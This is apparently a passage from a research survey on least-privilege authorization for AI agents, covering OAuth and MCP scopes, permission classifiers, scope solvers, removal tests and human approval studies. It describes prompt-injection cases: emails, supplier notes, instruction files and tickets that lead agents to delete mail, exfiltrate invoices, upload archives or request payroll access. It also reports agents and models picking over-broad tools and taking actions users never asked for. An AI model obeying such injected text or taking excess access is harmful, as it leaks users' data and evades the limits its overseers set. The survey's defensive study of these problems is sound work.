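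Deployed agents face a harder problem because they have to write their own requests. They might ask for too little or name a permission that doesn't exist. Xu left these errors out to isolate the choice between sufficient grants.

### Acquiring permissions step by step

An agent can also start with little access and request more as it goes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends this approach, but it could leave the agent with more access than if it had planned ahead. With the three invented permissions above, an agent working on T4 would take "Manage tickets" to read the ticket and then "Manage invoices" to read the invoice. If it then had to look up the customer's record, it would need "Read everything", which would have been enough from the start. It could then perform six operations, instead of the four that "Read everything"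 allows.

Xu used Google's table to simulate 23,448 workflows of two to eight operations. Taking the narrowest grant at every step led to the smallest grant for the whole workflow in 98.8% to 99.5% of cases. Always taking the widest minimal grant led to a larger grant than necessary in 5.5%. The choice at each step therefore seems to matter more than how grants add up across steps. Each workflow stayed within a single Google interface, though office tasks often cross between interfaces, and Xu didn't run this test on Graph, where permissions overlap more.

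### Finer permissions

Vendors could solve part of the problem by offering narrower permissions. In principle, a vendor can settle any conflict between two minimal grants by adding a permission for only the operations they share. For T4, the shared operations are reading invoices and reading tickets, the only two the task needs.

Xu thinks this is realistic when the competing grants cover the same area at different levels of detail, as may be true of 41% to 67% of conflicting pairs. Another 28% to 46% would need a permission that spans services the vendor keeps separate, which vendors are less likely to offer.

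A new permission has no effect until somebody uses it. Office 365 for IT Pros recommends assigning someone to watch for new Graph permissions and tell colleagues about them. One of the three it reported in August, AppRegistration.Create, was documented but not yet available in the writer's organisation. Developers also have to request the narrow permission instead of a broad one. Longo and colleagues found that many Microsoft 365 applications request overly broad, organisation-wide permissions.

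The number of permissions can also grow very quickly if vendors try to cover the details of each action. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that OAuth scopes cover an operation but not the specific values used in it. With an ordinary scope, a bank can let an agent make transfers but can't limit it to sending $100 to Bob. If the bank offered a separate scope for each combination of 1,000 recipients and 10 amount ranges, it would need 10,000 scopes for transfers alone. Microsoft, for comparison, lets an application request at most 400 permissions.

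Even 10,000 scopes wouldn't cover a request to pay a quarter of the user's balance, because nobody knows the amount until the agent checks the balance. A newer extension of OAuth lets a request specify exact values, but Sharma and colleagues object that every call would then need its own approval. Users who have to approve many calls tend to switch on automatic approval, which removes the protection.

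### Filters on records and columns

A company can also keep a broad permission and filter the data it covers. This is easiest in a database. *Compliance in Databases* (2026) describes row-level security, in which the database itself adds a condition to each query. For T4, the condition would require the invoice to belong to the ticket's customer, whatever query the agent wrote. As with the attribute-based rules described earlier, this works only if a trusted system identifies the agent's current ticket to the database.

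Some columns may also need protection. An agent answering a billing question needs the amount and the due date but probably not the customer's bank details. The company can create a view, which is a stored query that returns only some of the columns or rows, and let the agent read that instead of the table. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) defines each permission more narrowly, as a combination of a table, a column and an operation.

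A separate permission for each operation on each column would be precise, but a database with 50 tables of 20 columns each and four operations would have 4,000 permissions. The benchmark derives the permissions each question needs from a query an expert has already written. A company has no such query when an agent gets a new question, so it has to predict which permissions to grant, and finer permissions make that harder.

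Outside databases, the available filters depend on the vendor. Microsoft's "Selected" permissions for SharePoint, its document-sharing service, give an application no access until someone assigns it a particular site, list or file. An agent that summarises one contract can receive read access to that contract alone.

But if the agent handles 40 contracts a day, a person or program must make and remove 40 assignments. Each assignment to a file stops the file from inheriting its folder's permissions, and SharePoint limits how many items can have their own permissions. The program that assigns whole sites also needs full control of every site. The company has then narrowed the agent's access by creating another very powerful program, although that program doesn't have to use a language model.

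Microsoft's email service has a similar filter, which limits a permission such as Mail.Read to certain mailboxes. *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* warns that the filter has no effect if the application still holds an older, organisation-wide Mail.Read permission, because the application gets the combined access of both. The command for testing the filter ignores those older permissions, so it can report that a mailbox is out of reach when the application can read it.

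Changes to this filter take between 30 minutes and two hours to apply. An agent that needs one mailbox for five minutes might have to wait for access, then keep it long after the task ends. The filter is therefore better for setting the most a role can access, such as limiting every support agent to the support team's mailboxes, than for granting permissions for a single task. It also can't limit access to particular messages within a mailbox.

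### Narrow tools around broad credentials

If the vendor offers neither a narrow permission nor a suitable filter, the company can build the restriction into the tool. The tool holds the broad credential, and the agent can only call the tool. Google's *Tools*, part of the documentation for its open-source database toolbox, contrasts two kinds of tool. A general tool runs any query that the model writes, which Google considers safe only under a developer's supervision. A custom tool contains a fixed query, and the model fills in a few values.

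For T4, the query could be:

```
SELECT number, amount, due_date
FROM invoices
WHERE customer = $1
```

This tool doesn't let the agent change or delete anything, see other tables or read bank details. If the model chooses which customer to look up, it can still choose the wrong one. Google's toolbox can instead fill in a value from the user's verified login token, which the model can't alter. For T4, the company would have to arrange for the token to identify the ticket's customer. The tool would then limit the operation, the type of resource and the records.

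Limiting the data a tool returns is useful even when the agent's call is legitimate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats returned data as a separate level of least privilege, alongside which tools the agent can see, when it may call them and with what inputs. A tool can remove sensitive fields from the result before the model reads it.

Ready-made tools often allow more than a task needs. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that many official MCP servers, the programs that provide tools to agents, copy the operations of the underlying interface. The server for Snowflake, a data platform, included a tool that accepted any query. Companies that want narrower tools have to build and maintain their own, which includes updating a fixed query whenever the tables behind it change.

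The credential inside the tool remains broad, and the database receives only the server's identity, not that of the agent or person making the request. The tool must therefore check who is calling it. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,137 MCP servers and found that 46.4% had no authorisation check, or reused an earlier approval without checking who was calling. Once a permitted agent has used such a server, another program that can reach it may be able to use the same access. The figure describes MCP servers in general, and a company's own narrow tools may be better or worse.

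Fixed queries also cause under-grants. If Harlow writes in its ticket that it has already paid an invoice, the agent needs the payment records, and the tool above can't fetch them. The company can write another tool for payments, then perhaps one for refunds and one for changes of address. Each is in effect a new permission, so role mining and attribute-based rules can use it like any other. But each tool adds a column to the table of tasks, and somebody has to work out which tasks need it.

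## Predicting a task's permissions from its description

Narrow roles, rules and tools help only if a person or a program picks the right ones when a request arrives. A request such as "remind Harlow about invoice 77" doesn't name the permissions it needs. A company could train a classifier to predict them from the text, let the agent plan its calls and compute the narrowest permissions that cover the plan, or ask a language model what the task needs. The classifier with the most detailed public results removes most of the surplus access a role grants, but leaves about one task in five without a permission it needs.

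### A classifier under a role ceiling

Noyan tested this design on TechCorp, the invented company whose role ceilings cover nearly every task but are far too wide for most of them. The classifier is RoBERTa-large, a text-reading model with 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It reads the task description and gives each of the 15 permissions a score between 0 and 1. The agent receives a permission if

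score ≥ the cutoff for that permission's risk tier, and the role ceiling includes the permission.

Noyan trained the model on 500 of the 600 labelled tasks and tested it on the other 100. Training took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. The recommended cutoffs are 0.8 for the riskiest permissions, 0.6 for the middle tier and 0.4 for the least risky.

Suppose the six-permission company from earlier adopts the same design, and an agent has to send Harlow an invoice reminder (T2), which needs permissions b and d. The scores and risk tiers here are invented:

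| Permission | Risk | Score | Cutoffs 0.8/0.6/0.4 | Cutoffs 0.7/0.5/0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: read customer records | middle | 0.55 | refuse | grant |
| b: read invoices | middle | 0.95 | grant | grant |
| c: read support tickets | low | 0.35 | refuse | grant |
| d: send external email | high | 0.74 | refuse | grant |
| e: read payroll | high | 0.02 | refuse | refuse |
| f: export files | high | 0.03 | refuse | refuse |

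With the stricter cutoffs, the agent can read the invoice but can't email the customer, so the task fails. With the looser ones, the task succeeds, but the agent can also read customer records and tickets.

Choosing a cutoff means weighing the costs of these two errors. Let p be the probability that the task needs the permission. Granting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of an over-grant), and withholding it has an expected cost of p × (cost of an under-grant). The company should therefore grant it when

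p > cost of an over-grant / (cost of an over-grant + cost of an under-grant).

A cutoff of 0.8 is right if an unnecessary email permission is four times as harmful as a missing one. Suppose the task has a 0.74 probability of needing the permission, and count the harm of a missing permission as 1. The expected harm is then 0.26 × 4 = 1.04 if the company grants the permission and 0.74 if it withholds it, so it should withhold it. A company that considers the two errors equally bad should use a cutoff of 0.5 and grant the permission.

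This treats the scores as true probabilities, which they probably aren't. Most tasks don't need most permissions, so Noyan's training gives up to ten times as much weight to the cases where a task does need one, which pushes the scores up. With tenfold weight, an otherwise perfect classifier would give a score of 0.8 when the true probability was about 0.29. A company should therefore choose its cutoffs by counting errors on labelled tasks, as Noyan did.

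Noyan compared the classifier with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose language model from 2025. Haiku received the list of permissions and six examples, and reported its confidence for each permission. In the table, surplus risk is the sum of a task's over-granted permissions, each weighted from 1 to 3 by risk tier. Precision is the share of a permission's grants that tasks needed, averaged across permissions.

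| Model and cutoffs | Tasks missing a needed permission | Surplus risk per task | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, 0.8 for all | 27% | 0.42 | 0.941 |
| RoBERTa-large, 0.8/0.6/0.4 | 21% | 0.53 | 0.915 |
| RoBERTa-large, 0.5/0.3/0.1 | 16% | 0.97 | 0.832 |
| Haiku 4.5, 0.8 for all | 22% | 0.67 | 0.895 |
| Haiku 4.5, 0.8/0.6/0.4 | 14% | 0.91 | 0.865 |
| Haiku 4.5, 0.5/0.3/0.1 | 10% | 2.88 | 0.697 |

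At the intermediate cutoffs of 0.7/0.5/0.3, the two models have almost the same combined accuracy score (0.881 for RoBERTa and 0.886 for Haiku), but they make different mistakes. RoBERTa left 21% of tasks without a needed permission and gave 23% an unnecessary one. For Haiku, the figures were 11% and 42%.

Before the experiments, Noyan required that, for real use, fewer than 10% of tasks lack a needed permission and precision be at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both conditions. RoBERTa reached the required precision at its stricter settings but always left too many tasks without a needed permission. Haiku narrowly missed the precision requirement at one end of its range and the 10% limit at the other. With only 100 test tasks, the true share of tasks lacking a permission could plausibly be between 14% and 30% for RoBERTa, which scored 21%, and between 6% and 19% for Haiku, which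 scored 11%. RoBERTa's failure to meet the 10% limit is therefore fairly certain. Haiku may meet it, but grants too many permissions.

Noyan also calculated the effect of using a fixed list of approved cases, instead of the classifier, to decide when an agent may send external email. Precision rose to 0.940, and the share of tasks missing a permission fell to 18%. Similar fixes for other permissions would each help less, because the remaining under-grants are spread about evenly across 12 permissions.

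Together, the classifier and the role ceiling removed 84.4% of the risk-weighted access of an agent that holds all 15 permissions, compared with 27.9% for the ceiling alone. The classifier removed 78.3% of the access that the ceiling left, which is the more relevant figure for a company that already has role ceilings. The average agent ended up with about 2.4 permissions instead of 11.5. It still held 4.85 risk points per task, of which only about 0.5 were surplus.

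The ceiling also withheld a needed permission from two tasks that the classifier had handled correctly, which raised the share of blocked tasks from 21% to 23%.

The classifier would probably do worse at a real company, at least initially. Noyan trained and tested it on the same six departments, so it may have learned what each department usually needs instead of how to infer needs from a task's description. The design also fixes the permissions before work starts, so it can't adjust them when a new need emerges, as with the invoice dispute among the tickets in T1.

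### Matching requests to tools

A classifier with one output per permission is manageable for 15 permissions but awkward for thousands. *CAPMAS* (2026), a system for passing permissions between agents, instead compares the request with written descriptions of the available tools. A text encoder turns both into lists of numbers and is trained to place each request close to the tools it needs. For example, "Salary of Project Phoenix lead" should be near the description of a tool that searches for project information.

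The best version of the encoder retrieved a perfect set of permissions for about 91% of requests on average, in 17 milliseconds, and never selected more than 10 of 3,176 tools. If "perfect" only means that the set included everything needed, a task that needs three tools could still have received seven extra. The requests were synthetic, and the encoder had been trained on all the tools. When a company adds or changes a service, it can retrain the encoder in about 100 minutes on one graphics processor. It also has to keep the tool descriptions accurate, because whoever writes them influences which tools the encoder selects.

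According to Zhou and Zhang, *CAPMAS* then issues a token that agents can narrow but not widen when they pass it on. This prevents a helper agent from gaining extra access, but it can't correct an initial selection that was too broad.

Sharma and colleagues also limit the guesswork to the start of a task, when a language model translates the request into a restricted formal language. Ordinary code then checks every later call against that translation. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more access than the user intended. The code would then enforce the wrong limits.

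### Computing the narrowest scopes for a plan

Once a company knows which calls an agent will make, it can calculate which OAuth scopes to grant. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this outside the agent. The agent submits a plan that lists its calls. MiniScope computes the narrowest scopes that allow them and asks the user to approve any that the agent doesn't already have. It also keeps the user's credentials and rejects any later call outside the approved scopes.

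To compare scopes, MiniScope reads each service's public documentation and lists the methods (the individual operations in a programming interface) that each scope allows. If one scope's methods are a subset of another's, it places the first below the second in a hierarchy. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be reached through more than one branch of this hierarchy. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can then produce a needlessly broad total, so MiniScope chooses all the scopes together with an integer program:

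minimise Σ cost(s) × x_s, subject to Σ x_s ≥ 1 over the scopes that allow call c, for every call c in the plan.

Here x_s is 1 if the agent gets scope s and 0 otherwise, and cost(s) is the number of methods that s allows.

The software with three permissions from the previous section shows how this works. "Read everything" (R) allows four operations, while "Manage invoices" (I) and "Manage tickets" (K) allow two each. To answer a billing ticket (T4), the agent must read an invoice and a ticket, so the solver minimises

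4x_R + 2x_I + 2x_K, subject to x_R + x_I ≥ 1 and x_R + x_K ≥ 1.

"Read everything" has a weight of 4, and the two "Manage" permissions together also total 4, so the solver could pick either option. Similarly, *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* found that many tasks have no single smallest grant. If the company gives an operation that changes data three times the weight of one that reads it, the two "Manage" permissions total 8 and the solver picks "Read everything". Zhu and colleagues leave the choice of weights open to allow this kind of adjustment.

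The default cost has two weaknesses. It counts shared methods twice, so two scopes that allow 10 methods each and share eight have a total cost of 20, although together they allow only 12. The solver would therefore choose a single scope that allows 15. The cost also ignores how many records a scope covers. In Google Calendar, the general scope for reading events allows fewer methods than the one limited to events the user owns, so the general scope looks narrower.

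Zhu and colleagues also gave language models the same plans and scope tables and asked them to find the least-privilege scopes. Three commercial models from 2025 matched the solver's answer 70% to 83% of the time, and two open models matched it 20% to 34% of the time. When a plan involved several applications, GPT-5's scopes allowed 12% more methods on average than the solver's, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's allowed nearly 50% more. The solver is correct by definition in this comparison, because its own cost function determines the right answer. Still, the models had all the information they needed, and there is little reason to use a model for a calculation that a solver does exactly. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time, while asking GPT-5 cost about six cents per request for tasks across several applications.

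Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to check the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail, and found six that requested more permissions than their listed actions needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector listed only read actions but also requested permission to change and delete messages. Its scopes allowed 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The companies may have changed these settings since December 2025.

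However, the solver minimises permissions for the plan, which may include unnecessary steps. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and the solver correctly determines that this needs full access to Gmail. The attack fails only if the user notices the broad request and refuses it. An attack that stays within scopes the user has already approved doesn't trigger a permission request.

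Relying on the user also means interrupting them. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope prompted the simulated user for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how readily that user granted lasting permission.

### Asking a model what the task needs

A model can list the permissions a task needs without training data or scope tables, but current evidence suggests that models do this unreliably. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* on 120 tasks for coding agents, which write and run software. The model received the task and its environment and had to specify which files the agent could read, write or execute. Human reviewers had checked the reference answers.

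Frontier models often left out permissions that the agent needed while granting others that were unused or sensitive. Telling a model to be stricter or more generous would therefore fix one error and worsen the other. More reasoning time didn't help either. It made each model more consistent in either granting too many permissions or granting too few for the task to work.

Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the prediction into two steps. The model first simulates the task and lists everything it may need, then checks whether each entry is justified and how sensitive it is. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too few permissions, and reduced successful attacks on every model they tested.

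*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher error rates, partly because of how it counts errors. The study tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on requests about email, online shopping and files. In one test, the model chose from 20 skills, the instruction packages mentioned earlier. In another, it received a skill that stated its own limits and chose tools for the request. Several skills or tools could usually do the job, and the broader ones were often easier to use because they needed fewer details.

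The models failed on 36% to 53% of the skill choices and 45% to 67% of the tool choices, mostly by selecting something too broad. They failed on only 3% to 17% of skill choices when the request made the necessary access fairly clear, but on 75% to 87% when it suggested a wider scope than the user needed. An employee's request to "sort out my inbox" could easily cause this kind of error.

Li and colleagues' published figures imply that 17% to 29% of models' tool choices had too little privilege. For Claude Opus 4.7, about 26% were exactly right, 47% were too broad and 27% were too narrow. These figures fit Yan and colleagues' finding that models make both kinds of error. Li and colleagues conclude that models always err towards more privilege, but they count an answer as a failure only if it is too broad or missing.

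The rate of over-broad tool choices may also be somewhat inflated, because any tool outside the reference set counts as too broad, even one with equally limited powers. The skill test also didn't include an instruction to minimise privilege. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* included one and reported much better results, but its models saw only options that were sufficient for the task. Clear instructions probably help, but we don't know how much they help when the model must also work out which options are sufficient.

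Even so, Li and colleagues have good evidence that a written limit doesn't reliably restrain a model. In the tool test, the model was given the skill's limits but often chose tools beyond them. The researchers recommend enforcing limits in software outside the model.

Training can make a model more restrained. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on 1,500 tasks, penalizing it for using more authority than a task required. On 500 new tasks, the share of runs that used excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the share of tasks completed safely rose from 64% to 98%. The tasks were synthetic, and results varied when the training was repeated. On a smaller test, models from two other training runs completed about 86% of tasks safely, compared with 98% for the model Tu and Tu selected.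 The training changes what an agent tries to do but not what its credentials allow, and Tu and Tu present it as an addition to permission checks.

### Learning from written procedures

A written procedure is a better guide to a task's needs than a log of past runs, because it lists the steps the work requires rather than whatever an agent happened to do. If the procedure for T4 is to open the ticket, look up the invoice and reply, it is fairly clear which permissions to grant.

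*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) uses this idea to train agents that delegate parts of a task to helper agents and decide which tools and files each helper may use. A language model turned published skills into concrete tasks with step-by-step procedures. A second agent carried out the tasks by following the procedures, and another model discarded runs with errors, leaving 2,871 of 4,413 runs. The training examples omit the procedures, so the trained agent has to infer the permissions from the task.

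| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Share of granted tools that were needed | Share of granted file access that was needed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.9% | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| After training | 73.3% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Trained without the procedures | 63.6% | 38.3% | 53.5% |
| Trained without discarding bad runs | 57.7% | 30.5% | 49.2% |

In one example, the agent had to judge from satellite images whether a boundary had moved. The untrained model gave its image analyst a whole folder and three tools, while the trained model gave it two images, a data file and one tool. The trained model also completed all five rounds of the task, while the untrained model completed four.

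The procedures account for most of the improvement in permissions, since training without them barely raised the precision of file access. But even the full method gave helpers a good deal of file access they didn't need. The benchmark directly measures only how tight the permissions are, so missing permissions show up only as tasks the agent fails to complete.

This approach depends on a company having procedures that match the work and contain no unnecessary steps. *SkillScope* found excess actions in nearly a tenth of published skills, and describes one that tracks periods of focused work. When a user asks for a graph of the last seven days, the skill also sends the report to an outside Telegram account. An agent trained on that procedure would learn that making a graph requires permission to send data out.

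### Testing a permission by removing it

A company can check a predicted permission by removing it and rerunning the task. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to the instruction files that coding agents read before working on a software project. An attacker can make the agent request extra access by adding an instruction to such a file.

In *Aletheia*'s example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function, but an instruction file also tells the agent to upload an archive to another computer. A language model translates this instruction into permissions to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the other computer. *Aletheia* runs the task once with all three permissions, then once with each one removed in turn, always from the same starting point. If the renamed function passes its tests without the connection, the task didn't need it, and *Aletheia*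 flags the file.

The method detected all 314 attacks in a test and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless files. It took about 44 seconds and cost 22 cents per file. That is cheap for checking an instruction file once, but adding it to every short office task would be slow.

It is also better at detecting suspicious permissions than at finding the smallest sufficient set. Suppose the agent for T4 holds "Read everything", "Manage invoices" and "Manage tickets". The agent can still answer the ticket if it loses any one of them, so all three look unnecessary, but the task fails if the company removes all three. To find a smaller set, the company would have to remove permissions one after another without restoring them, rerunning the task each time, and the result would depend on the order. Luo and colleagues' sandbox experiments, described under role mining, avoid this by testing combinations.

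*SkillScope* also removes an action and reruns the task, but it separately checks whether the user's request authorised the action, because a task can need something the user never agreed to. An action counts as excessive if it fails either check. On 200 hand-labelled skills, the method scored 94.5% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. *SkillScope* then rewrites the skills so that excessive actions run only when a task calls for them. This cut such actions by 89%, and the agents still completed every task in the test.

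Both methods need a resettable environment, as Luo and colleagues' experiments did, and a reliable way to tell whether the task succeeded. It is easy to check automatically whether a function passes its tests, but harder to judge whether a reply to Harlow is good enough. The tests must also be independent of the suspect instructions, or an attacker could define success to include the upload.

### How the designs fail, and what a role ceiling adds

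| Design | Over-grants | Under-grants | Upkeep | Effect of a manipulated description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Few, often for broad permissions such as reading databases | About one task in five at TechCorp | New labelled tasks when permissions or departments change | Can raise the scores directly |
| Solver | Few beyond the plan, unless the scopes are broad | Few for the stated plan, with a new request if the plan changes | Current tables of methods and scopes | Can add steps to the plan, but the user sees any new scopes |
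| Asking a model | Common, especially if a broad option is easier | Common | Little, apart from retesting when the model changes | Can persuade the model to ask for more |
| Removing permissions | Few, if the tests are good | Possible when one permission can replace another | A sandbox and tests for each kind of task | Little, if the tests are independent |

A company could combine these designs, for example by choosing the scopes with a solver and using removal tests to produce labels for a classifier. For routine office work, a classifier is probably the most practical starting point, because it is fast and runs before the agent has read anything an attacker might have written. Noyan argues that a small classifier can keep working as agents become more capable, because it classifies the user's request, not the agent's behaviour.

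That argument fails if an attacker can write part of the request. Noyan tested only legitimate tasks and expects the classifier to grant too much when someone has tampered with the description. In T4, the customer writes the ticket. If the company passes the full text to the classifier, a customer could add that the agent must export payroll to resolve the problem, which could raise the scores for reading payroll (e) and exporting files (f) above any cutoff. Giving the classifier only the workflow's label, "answer billing ticket", would be safer, but the label leaves out details that might show which permissions this ticket needs.

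The role ceiling protects against this because it doesn't depend on the description. An agent working for Ana can't receive e or f, whatever the ticket contains. The agent could still receive permission to send external email (d), which is enough to leak Harlow's invoices.

A ceiling therefore helps more in some departments than in others. If an attacker made the classifier approve everything at TechCorp, the ceiling would still remove nearly half of the risk in Legal and Compliance, but only a sixth in Engineering.

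This benefit hardly shows up in ordinary tests. In Noyan's tests, adding the ceiling to the classifier removed only 0.2% more of the risk-weighted access, all of it from the two tasks that needed the permissions they lost. With the classifier running first, the rules against dangerous combinations of permissions never took effect. Noyan argues that companies should test such backups with the earlier protections switched off, since the backups matter only when those protections fail.

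A ceiling can't restore a permission that the classifier wrongly withheld, so a company might be tempted to give the agent its full role whenever a task gets stuck. At TechCorp, doing this for the 21% of tasks that the classifier blocked would shrink the cut in risk-weighted access from 84% to about 72%, if those tasks are typical. Adding only the missing permission would keep the cut above 82%, if each blocked task lacked just one.

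## Issuing and adjusting permissions while the agent works

Whatever method a company uses to predict a task's permissions, it has to turn the prediction into a credential that its systems accept. The prediction may prove too narrow partway through the task, and the company then has to decide whether to give the agent more access.

### One billing ticket from start to finish

Suppose Ana asks an agent to answer Harlow's billing ticket (T4). The agent only drafts the answer, which Ana then sends, so it needs permission to read invoices (b) and support tickets (c). The company grants the permissions that appear in all three of these sets:

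granted = user's rights ∩ role ceiling ∩ predicted needs

Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents*, a guide from a company that sells identity software, recommends intersecting the user's permissions with the agent's. Noyan tested the role ceiling together with the predicted needs. Using all three sets guards against more kinds of mistake:

| Who asks for T4 | User's rights | Role ceiling | Predicted needs | Granted |
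|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d | b, c | b, c |
| Dee, with a ticket that mentions a payroll export | a to f | a, b, c, d | b, c, e, f | b, c |
| Cal | b, e, f | a, b, c, d | b, c | b |

In Dee's case, the ticket's text misled the classifier, and Dee's own rights would have allowed the mistake, but the ceiling removes e and f. In Cal's case, the agent can't read the ticket, so somebody in support should take over the task. If a ticket arrives at night and the workflow system starts the agent by itself, no user's rights can limit the agent, so the other two sets have to be right.

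AWS puts the three limits in different places. A "permission boundary" on the agent's standing role sets the ceiling, and a session policy attached to a temporary credential sets the task's limits. The call also carries the user's identity, so the system holding the data can check it too. AWS recommends credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes. Microsoft advises against creating a new identity for every task, and recommends keeping the agent's identity stable and putting the time limit on its access, which drops back to a small baseline when the work ends.

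The agent now asks for invoice 77. Microsoft wants every system that receives a call to check the role and scope itself, rather than assume the program running the agent has done so. The billing system therefore checks that the token is valid and covers reading invoices, and the rules described earlier check that the invoice is Harlow's.

If the agent finishes the draft in four minutes, a 15-minute credential keeps working for another 11. The company can revoke it when the agent finishes, but a system that checks only the expiry time will still accept it. Expiry is still a useful backup because it works even if the revocation fails.

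### Scopes that accumulate

MCP, the standard that connects many agents to their tools, builds on OAuth. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how an agent can start with few scopes and add more:

1. The client, which is the program around the model, calls a server without a token. The server refuses and names the scope it requires, such as reading tickets.
2. The client requests that scope from an authorization server, which asks the user if necessary and issues a token for that one MCP server.
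3. The client sends the token with every request, and the server checks that the token is meant for it.
4. If a later call needs more, the server refuses again and lists the missing scopes.
5. The client requests a new token with the old scopes plus the missing ones, then retries the call, at most a few times.

Because each token works on only one server, someone who steals the billing server's token can't use it on the payroll server. But authorization is optional in MCP, and servers that communicate through a local process take their credentials from the environment instead.

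In step 5, the client keeps the old scopes when it requests the missing one. Otherwise the agent would lose access to tickets when it gained access to invoices, then lose invoices when it requested tickets again. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* reports that the protocol's official example client got stuck in an endless loop of this kind before the July 2026 revision told clients to combine scopes.

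However, combining them means that access only grows. Suppose one MCP server covers all the company's customer systems, and the client keeps the same authorization all day. After summarising tickets (T1), sending an invoice reminder (T2) and answering a billing ticket (T4), the client's token covers a, b, c and d, which is Ana's whole role. The step-up procedure does not remove scopes when a task ends. A company that wants task-scoped access has to start each task with a fresh authorization and carry over no earlier scopes.

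The first request can also be too broad, because the client requests every scope the server advertises if the server's first refusal doesn't name one. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore tells servers to advertise only a minimal set, and lists advertising every scope as a common mistake. But it also lets a server ask for related scopes, or ones the client will probably need soon. This spares the user repeated approvals but over-grants any scope the task never uses.

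An approval also remains valid for as long as the token does. WorkOS, which sells login software, gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database using a scope the user granted three hours earlier. MCP has no standard way for the server to require a person to confirm again.

### When the task turns out to need more

An agent investigating an incident may start with permission to read only the incident ticket, which lists a recent code change as the cause. The agent now needs access to the code repository. The company can refuse, ask a person to decide, grant the access automatically if it lies within the role ceiling, or have the agent look for another way to investigate.

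Refusal is right if the repository is beyond the ceiling, but the agent might then try to read the same files through a web page. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners handle such requests, recommends that tools let people choose between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach.

Automatic grants avoid delays, but an agent following an attacker's instructions can also request access. If the company approves every request within the ceiling, that agent can collect the entire role one permission at a time. It would be safer to automatically grant only the access that a trusted record connects to the task, such as read access to the one repository that the incident system lists for the failing service. In T4, if Harlow complains that an invoice went to an old address, the agent could receive access to only Harlow's customer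 record under the same rule.

When replanning works, the agent needs no additional permissions. For example, the incident system may already hold a summary of recent changes, which could be enough. But agents can't be relied on to look for such routes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six chose a needlessly powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

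The remaining option is to ask a person for approval, which Microsoft recommends for high-impact actions such as deleting or exporting data. Okta describes a version in which the request goes to the reviewer's phone and the agent doesn't get the extra access until the reviewer approves it. Approval protects the company only if the reviewer can tell a good request from a bad one.

### How well people judge requests

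Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably fine, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Experiments that include requests known to be unsafe are more informative.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each judge 12 requests, half of which were unsafe. In one example, a user wants an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent follows an instruction hidden in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both approved, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

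| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

People shown more information clearly made better decisions. The benefit of arranging it differently is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two rows is 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half the requests they saw were unsafe. Reviewers at work might see one unsafe request in a thousand and are likely to be less alert. Reviewing 200 requests a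 day at 33 seconds each would also take them almost two hours.

Having users write permission rules in advance may not help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action blocked 60% of the excessive ones, while those who first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked only 40%. The rule-setters had chosen "ask me" for 81% of their rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw.

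The comparison is slightly weaker than a fully randomised one, because Yan assigned the later recruits only to the group that wrote rules. In a third group, a model selected which actions a person should review. It flagged all seven excessive actions, and the reviewers approved 46% of them. Some approvals were reasonable, such as letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but about two in five reviewers also let it read private messages.

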